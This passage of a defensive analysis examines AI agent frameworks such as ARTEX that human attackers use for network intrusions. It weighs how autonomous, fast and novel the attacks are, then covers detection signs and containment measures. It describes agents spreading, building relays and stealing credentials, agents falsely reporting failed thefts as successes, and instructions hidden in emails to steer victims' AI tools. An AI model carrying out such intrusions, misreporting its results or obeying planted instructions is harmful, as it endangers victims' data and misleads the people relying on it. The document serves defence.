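When the direct connections failed, the agents might have looked for another route on their own and set up the relay. The operator might also have noticed the failure and either told the agents to find another route or built the relay by hand. The traces on the provider's servers could look much the same in each case.

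Decipher's best argument is the pace of the intrusion. The intruder built the relay within minutes while also collecting data and spreading to other servers, which one person would struggle to do by hand. This is good evidence that software carried out many of the steps, but weaker evidence that it decided to build the relay. Decipher presents "autonomously" as a finding, but it is a reasonable guess.

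The attackers' own consoles provide better evidence. Check Point saw from inside them that attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities, "often with very little human involvement". In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents produced 400,791 messages. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken an operator more than 1,100 hours, or about 46 days without a break, so it's very unlikely that anyone approved every step. The agents also mistook failures for thefts, which a person reading along might have noticed.

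According to CrowdStrike, Vapor Panda's operator was more involved and stepped in at certain decisions. At the Greek government body, the agent ran most of the commands, but it probably couldn't have got in without the old keys the operator supplied. Counting commands can therefore overstate the AI's contribution.

Guru and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in an earlier espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributes to a group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source penetration testing tools. The AI mapped the victims' systems, exploited a web server, collected keys and used them to move through a victim's cloud service. It also adapted to systems it hadn't expected. A person set the overall strategy and directed the final download of stolen data.

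Anthropic takes this to mean that the operator kept control of the most consequential decisions. The operator may also have had a practical reason, since a large download can set off an alarm and a mistake at that stage could waste all the earlier work.

Few of the attackers in Anthropic's sample gave the AI this much to do. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, while 69% used it to develop tools, mostly malware. The attackers' requests shifted slightly during the year towards work inside victims' networks, such as finding accounts and copying data out. Sophos reported that fully autonomous campaigns "remain unconfirmed at scale".

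Both studies predate ARTEX, which may have changed how attackers divide work between AI and people. GTG-1002 had to build its own software for coordinating the AI, and Guru and colleagues expected that such software would come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers. ARTEX, which is similar, became available as a free download a month after they published.

Cisco Talos says ARTEX needs relatively little operator input once a task begins. Talos also reports "full automation of the attack chain" by frameworks of this kind, but in the same article it calls autonomous lateral movement and exfiltration a likely next step. These statements are consistent only if the attack chain Talos saw stopped before those stages.

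The prediction may already have been out of date. Eleven days earlier, Kaspersky had described the attacks on schools and universities, in which a model planned the steps and wrote the commands while the intrusion spread to other machines. But several days passed between stages, and a person may have decided when to continue.

In November, the FBI wrote that ARTEX requires "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". In its December notice, it wrote "largely automated" instead, which fits better because Vapor Panda's operator did more than the earlier wording suggests. But an attack could be largely automated and use only a little AI. The FBI's list of material associated with the attackers includes scripts for trying passwords and testing login pages, which intruders were using long before language models.

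In the best-documented ARTEX campaigns, the agents chose and carried out most of the steps. People set the goals, and in Vapor Panda's case they also supplied stolen material and made some of the important decisions. Nobody has published enough about the internet provider case to say whether CyberStrikeAI also chose and carried out most of the steps there.

### Speed

The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from "initial targeting to privileged access" in under three hours. That is fast for a measurement that starts when the attacker first targets the victim, since many measures of intrusion speed start later. The measurement ends at privileged access, so it leaves out any later data search or theft.

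The FBI's figure applies to "some" cases, but the FBI doesn't say how many or give the typical time. The figure may describe only the fastest intrusions of a single group.

The attackers in those intrusions may also have started with some access already. Todd points out in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that they often used trust that organizations had already granted, for example to a supplier. An intruder who takes over a supplier's account may have broad rights in a customer's systems from the first login. If the measurement starts at that login, it leaves out the time spent compromising the supplier, which may have been the harder part.

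Human intruders can be quick too. THE Journal's *Fast-Moving Ransomware, Router-Based Espionage Threats Target Education and Small-Office Organizations* (2026) reports Microsoft's findings about Storm-1175, a ransomware group whose attacks take a few days, or sometimes less than 24 hours. The group gets in through a vulnerable web-facing system, creates new administrator accounts, spreads, collects credentials, interferes with security software and then deploys ransomware.

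These times don't show that ARTEX is eight times as fast, because they have different endpoints. The FBI stops counting when the attacker obtains administrator rights, and Storm-1175's attacks end well after that, with ransomware across the network. Storm-1175 might also obtain administrator rights within three hours.

Another possible benchmark is the 29 minutes given in the newsletter *Last Week in AI Security* (2026). This seems to be CrowdStrike's average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The intruder at the internet provider reached three other servers in less than half that time, but some intruders are much faster than the average. Some of the intrusions behind the average may also have involved AI, so it may not be a purely human benchmark.

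A fair comparison would give people and frameworks the same network and starting access, and measure how long each takes to reach the same result. It would report typical times and failures as well as the fastest successes. The university test of ARTEMIS came close to this design, but its main results were about how many vulnerabilities each tester found.

Real attacks allow only rough comparisons, such as the one between manual and automated exploration of the educational networks. Sophos estimates that STAC6994's agents did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks, but the agents were preparing for intrusions, not carrying them out.

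Working fast can also make an intrusion easier to detect. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as "forensically noisy", meaning it leaves many traces and may set off alerts. A ransomware gang may not mind this if it can finish before anyone responds. Spies often want to stay in a network for months, so they may work slowly on purpose to avoid attention. A slow human intrusion therefore doesn't show how fast its operator could have worked.

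There is better evidence that the frameworks let attackers pursue more targets than that they speed up a single intrusion. Vapor Panda pursued more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Even if ARTEX took as long on each one as a skilled person would, it would get through the list much sooner by running many intrusions at once. The frameworks plausibly make each intrusion faster too, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

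### Skill

According to the FBI, ARTEX lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. If so, many more people could carry out serious intrusions.

The known users of ARTEX are mostly experienced. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) names six groups that have abused it: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it links to China and "Sleet" for those it links to North Korea. Salt Typhoon was already known for breaking into American telecommunications companies. Microsoft writes that the six groups used ARTEX to accelerate "their existing workflows", such as exploring networks and attacking passwords, so they already knew how to do this work.

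Microsoft's list of six attackers may include some from the cases already known. Storm-0940 and Storm-3358 are the groups linked to the ConnectWise and South Korean attacks. Salt Typhoon and Vapor Panda may include some of the same people, because Vapor Panda overlaps with Earth Estries, which researchers often equate with Salt Typhoon.

The list is also a poor guide to how many beginners use ARTEX. Security companies name groups that they have followed for some time or that have done something worth investigating. Someone who downloads the framework, attacks a few businesses and gives up is unlikely to get a name. Intezer found thousands of consoles, and an unknown number could belong to such people.

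The failures suggest that the frameworks don't yet supply the skill of judging whether an attack has worked. The cryptocurrency operator's agents reported thefts that hadn't happened. Sophos saw a similar problem with STAC6994, whose agents claimed near-universal success against security products when the evidence didn't fully support it. A person reviewed and revised that work. For now, the frameworks may help experts more than beginners, because an expert can check an agent's claims and correct its course, while a beginner may believe them.

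But a beginner with many targets doesn't need to succeed often. The closest known match to what the FBI describes is the case of the low-skilled attacker who got into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls by moving on to easier targets. CyberStrikeAI's part in that case is unclear.

Anthropic's study gives the FBI's claim some indirect support. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the help the model could provide and the possible impact. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other components. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and the later group included more low- and mid-skill attackers using models in live operations.

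Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who writes short, lazy prompts might look like a beginner. The score measures potential as well as actual harm, so it can't show how often unskilled attackers succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The study shows that less skilled people were trying advanced work with AI. No one has yet proven that ARTEX makes them good at it. The FBI's claim plausibly describes what the software makes possible, but no public case clearly shows a beginner using ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI to complete a complex intrusion.

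### Novelty

Decipher opens its article by claiming that attackers' behaviour is undergoing "a fundamental shift in pace and adaptability". The alert from CISA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is more restrained. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the alert, *CISA* (2026), the frameworks let attackers work faster, hit more victims and try more routes, but with the same techniques.

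These positions are closer than they sound, since both include a change of pace. They differ on whether to call that change fundamental when the techniques are old.

Anthropic's study supports CISA less than it first appears to. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions, and every one fitted an existing MITRE ATT&CK category. But ATT&CK lists actions, and has no category for an AI that chooses the next action by itself. If an AI made every decision in an attack but used only known techniques, an analyst could still classify the whole attack without finding anything new.

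The group GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but it received the maximum risk score because of how its AI combined them. ATT&CK doesn't cover this kind of coordination, and Guru and colleagues argue that it should. Their evidence supports Decipher's view that how attackers work has changed in an important way.

For defenders, CISA's point is still more useful. A defence that blocks a technique works whether a person or an AI chose it. The FBI describes ARTEX agents trying to reach the servers that control a Windows network's logins. They tried several methods, including reusing stolen login material and running a standard remote administration tool. Endpoint protection, the security software on individual machines, blocked them. Switching methods quickly after a failure doesn't help an agent much if the software recognizes each method. The FBI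 doesn't name the victim or report whether the agents later found another way in.

Trying more routes can still change who gets hurt, because intruders now have time to try neglected systems that they used to pass over. It is fair to call this change "fundamental", but the word would be misleading if readers took it to mean that existing defences no longer work.

Sophos calls the evidence for entirely new types of attack "limited rather than absent" and thinks this evidence may grow as AI becomes more capable. LameHug may be one example. Security software often recognizes malware by the instructions stored inside it, but LameHug got some of its instructions from an AI model after infecting a machine, which made it much harder to analyse in advance.

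## What defenders can detect and do

Existing defences can still block familiar techniques, but defenders may have only minutes to react to whatever gets through. Official advice therefore covers how to recognize a framework and limit the damage it can do before anyone responds.

### Signs of a framework at work

The FBI's 5 December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), has the most detailed official list of signs. Most of them follow from how the frameworks work.

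A framework sends requests much faster than a person can, and may use several workers at once, so a victim's logs show sudden bursts. In its November alert, the FBI cites more than 500 requests that guessed folder names on a website. It also describes agents testing what stolen cloud credentials allowed them to do, at less than a second per check. Ordinary scanners produce bursts too, and most public websites receive them all the time, so a burst alone is poor evidence of a framework.

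The request that follows a failed one is more informative. The model uses the error message to write its next request, so the log shows a failure and then, seconds later, a slightly different attempt. A script can also retry, but only with variations its author prepared. If an error message names a missing field and the next request includes that field, a model or a person has probably read the message. Few people could keep this up for hours against several servers.

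Frameworks also tend to use new credentials immediately because their agents share findings, whereas a person might finish looking through the files first. To spot this, a defender has to connect a file read on one machine with a login on another, which usually means comparing two logs. That is a good reason to follow CISA's advice and collect logs on a separate, monitored platform. Another is that an intruder who controls a server may be able to delete the logs stored there.

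The FBI also lists accounts created within seconds, and related names that may contain sequential numbers. A person has to think of a name and fill in the details, while an agent can do both in one step. The numbers probably come from software numbering the accounts it creates. But schools and companies often create accounts in batches.

CISA adds two signs: disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine. Neither is specific to AI, but both suggest that an intruder is already inside, whereas a burst of requests may come from someone who never gets in.

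### Names and addresses

The word "artex" sometimes appears in file names as well as in the label on web requests. The FBI warns that attackers may change the label after they finish exploring, so a defender who searches only for "artex" could see the start of an intrusion and miss the rest.

Internet addresses are also weak evidence, because attackers often rent cloud servers, and when they stop paying, the hosting company can give the same address to another customer. The December notice lists about 100 addresses that the FBI has linked to attacks, but it advises organizations to investigate them before blocking any. Blocking the whole list might cut off a harmless business while the attacker continues from another address.

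The list is more useful for searching old logs. Defenders should examine any server that contacted a listed address during the attacks. At the internet provider, contact with the CyberStrikeAI console was the strongest evidence in the case.

Microsoft's detection advice relies more on behaviour. ThreatRoundup reports that Maniath and Jasmin published ready-made searches for Microsoft's Defender security software, and reproduces them under four headings. One covers the addresses and files from the provider case. The others cover web applications that start batches of labelled commands, applications that look for passwords and keys, and rapid commands combined with a new internal relay. Many web applications never need to open a command line, so one that suddenly does deserves attention, whether a person or an AI is responsible.

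### Too fast for people

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the frameworks easy to detect because they are noisy. The agency warns that this could change if developers of future frameworks prioritize stealth.

But an alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. The FBI warns that ARTEX may reach its objective before defenders can coordinate a response, and Cisco Talos writes that frameworks can work too fast for people to identify, assess and disrupt an attack. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) says more broadly that AI has "compressed the security cycle from days to minutes". That phrase comes from the introduction and isn't a measurement, and the report covers a period that ended in June, before ARTEX appeared.

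Much of the time between an alert and a response is spent waiting. The alert sits in a queue until an analyst reads it. The analyst then looks for confirmation and may phone the server's owner for permission to disconnect the server. This can take much longer at night. The intruder at the internet provider was querying subscriber records after about seven minutes, so even a good team could easily have been too late.

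The FBI therefore recommends that software automatically revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems before security staff examine what happened and decide what else to do. Isolating a machine usually means cutting its network connections but leaving it running so that investigators can still study it. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that faster response is also one aim of Countershift, a six-step approach that FBI Director Kash Patel promoted on 1 December.

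Containment has to be thorough because an agent can adapt to it. If the software revokes one password, the agent gets an ordinary login error and may try the next password it has found. ThreatRoundup advises replacing every password and key that a compromised application could read, because deleting a web shell leaves the attacker with any that were already copied. Isolating a machine shuts the agent out of it however many passwords the agent holds, but the agent may still be able to use them elsewhere, such as on a cloud service.

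### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company handles 100,000 logins a day and its detection rule wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them. Automatic containment would cut off ten legitimate users or programs every day. With one real intrusion a year, the company would have about 3,650 false alarms for each true one, and its staff would soon switch the rule off.

Plenty of innocent activity looks like a framework at work. A badly configured program might repeat a failed login all night, and an authorized tester might be running ARTEX itself. The damage from responding to a false alarm depends on which system is isolated. Isolating a web shop for half an hour loses some sales, but isolating a hospital's patient records could endanger people. An intruder might also trigger false alarms to make a company disconnect its own systems.

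In the British NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker mainly needs a technique that works, but a defender who wants software to be able to disconnect the payroll system needs the agreement of the people who run payroll, who will have to deal with the consequences if the software makes a mistake.

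CISA is more cautious than the FBI about automation. It asks organizations to designate people who can carry out containment measures approved and tested in advance. These people don't need to seek permission during an incident, but someone must still be available to act. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presents the alert as a call for speed, though its section on incidents is mostly about preparation.

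An organization could combine the two approaches by letting software act alone when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with ending a login session, and having a designated person decide on the most disruptive measures. Which actions to automate depends on the organization, which would have to test its rules against its own normal traffic.

More reliable alerts would also help. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes setting up decoy systems that attract autonomous attackers. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy, so its alerts are rarely false. An agent that tries everything it finds is also likely to try the decoy.

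IAPS also proposes using AI to sort the growing number of alerts. Martin reports Chismon's warning that autonomous AI defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. But a simple rule, such as isolating any server that tries to log in to a decoy, doesn't need AI.

### Measures that interrupt an intrusion

Some measures work without anyone seeing an alert, so the attacker's speed matters less.

Defenders can limit which systems a framework can reach. The FBI asks organizations to list everything they have on the internet, including easily forgotten systems such as supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps. It also recommends restricting administrators' consoles to trusted networks. That would have blocked the FortiGate attacker's usual way in, a login page open to the internet.

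CISA recommends **phishing-resistant multifactor authentication**, which adds a login step that a fake website can't capture, such as using a physical security key. An attacker who guesses a password still can't log in without completing that step. Some older login methods don't support it, which is a good reason to remove them, as CISA advises.

**Short-lived machine credentials.** The FBI warns that attackers are hijacking the accounts programs use, because activity on those accounts blends into normal business. A security key can't protect them, since a program can't tap one. The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with tokens that expire soon and permit only a specific task. A token from an old leak would then be useless. Narrow permissions matter just as much, because an agent can use a fresh token within seconds of finding it.

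CISA advises dividing networks into segments and giving each account only the access it needs, which makes lateral movement harder. ThreatRoundup suggests configuring databases to accept connections only from the servers that need them, and servers to connect only to approved outside destinations. Limiting outgoing traffic can interrupt both data exfiltration and command-and-control communication.

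The FBI warns that AI-driven attacks chain minor faults together, and advises fixing those that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data. Security teams often fix vulnerabilities in order of severity. A password left in a web page's code and an internal login page that accepts it might both rank low, but together they could give an attacker access to a customer database. Fixing them could come before fixing a severe flaw on an isolated test machine.

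The FBI recommends automated testing to find these paths before attackers do, because traditional penetration tests happen only periodically and measure resistance to attackers working at human speed. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were supposedly meant for this kind of automated testing.

The FBI also warns about the victim's own AI tools. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or invoice that such a tool reads, so the tool shouldn't be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

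### What would have helped the internet provider

The table matches these measures to the intruder's steps at the provider. The effects are estimates because little is public about how the provider had set up its network.

| The intruder's step | Possible measure | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands through a custom web application | Automated testing of the application | A chance to find the flaw first |
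| Reading stored credentials | Short-lived credentials | Little protection at the time, but more afterwards |
| Querying subscriber records | Narrow permissions for the application's database account | Fewer records within reach |
| Placing web shells on peer servers | Separate network segments and a login for the upload function | A good chance of confining the intruder to the first server |
| Building a relay | Equally strict outbound rules on every server | No peer that could serve as a relay |

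Routine patching probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in. A custom application doesn't get the security updates that a widely used product does, so the provider or its contractor would have had to find the flaw themselves. Stronger logins wouldn't have helped either if the vulnerable page didn't require a login.

Short-lived credentials would have offered limited protection. An application has to be able to obtain its current database password, so an intruder who controls the application usually can too. Even a password that expired after an hour would have outlasted the seven minutes, although the intruder could not have used a saved copy after that.

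Narrower database permissions would have been a better defense than restricting which servers could connect. If the application only ever needed to look up one subscriber at a time, the database could have refused requests that combined several sets of records. Restricting connections would probably not have stopped the first queries, because they came through the application's own server.

ThreatRoundup also recommends an alert when a server starts forwarding traffic for its peers. Such an alert could have exposed the relay, though perhaps too late to protect the subscriber records.

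Automatic isolation might have stopped all of these steps. ThreatRoundup advises defenders to treat it as an incident whenever a web application opens a command line, and to contain it before investigating. If the provider's software had isolated the first server within seconds of the first command, the intruder would have had little time to read or use the credentials. But the same rule would have taken the application offline if a harmless maintenance script had triggered it.

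### Evidence that the measures work

CISA, the FBI and the British NCSC broadly agree that familiar precautions still work. Their views are not fully independent, because CISA refers readers to the FBI's alert, the NCSC's advice, and articles by Google and Microsoft.

The British agency makes the strongest claim, that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. It is well placed to judge because it hears about incidents across many sectors, but the claim is a judgement rather than a measured success rate. It is much easier to name the one precaution that would have stopped a break-in after it happens than to apply every precaution to thousands of machines beforehand.

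Storm-0940's 151,000 failed logins show that guessing passwords quickly isn't enough to get into accounts, although it's unclear whether strong passwords or an extra login step protected them. ARTEX agents have searched for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software, which suggests that the attackers expected the software to hinder them.

There is less evidence for automatic containment. The closest thing to a test is the case in the FBI's alert where endpoint protection, which can act without waiting for a person, blocked ARTEX agents from moving to the servers that control logins. But blocking a recognized technique is much less disruptive than isolating a whole server, so the case doesn't show whether broader automation would be worth the false alarms.
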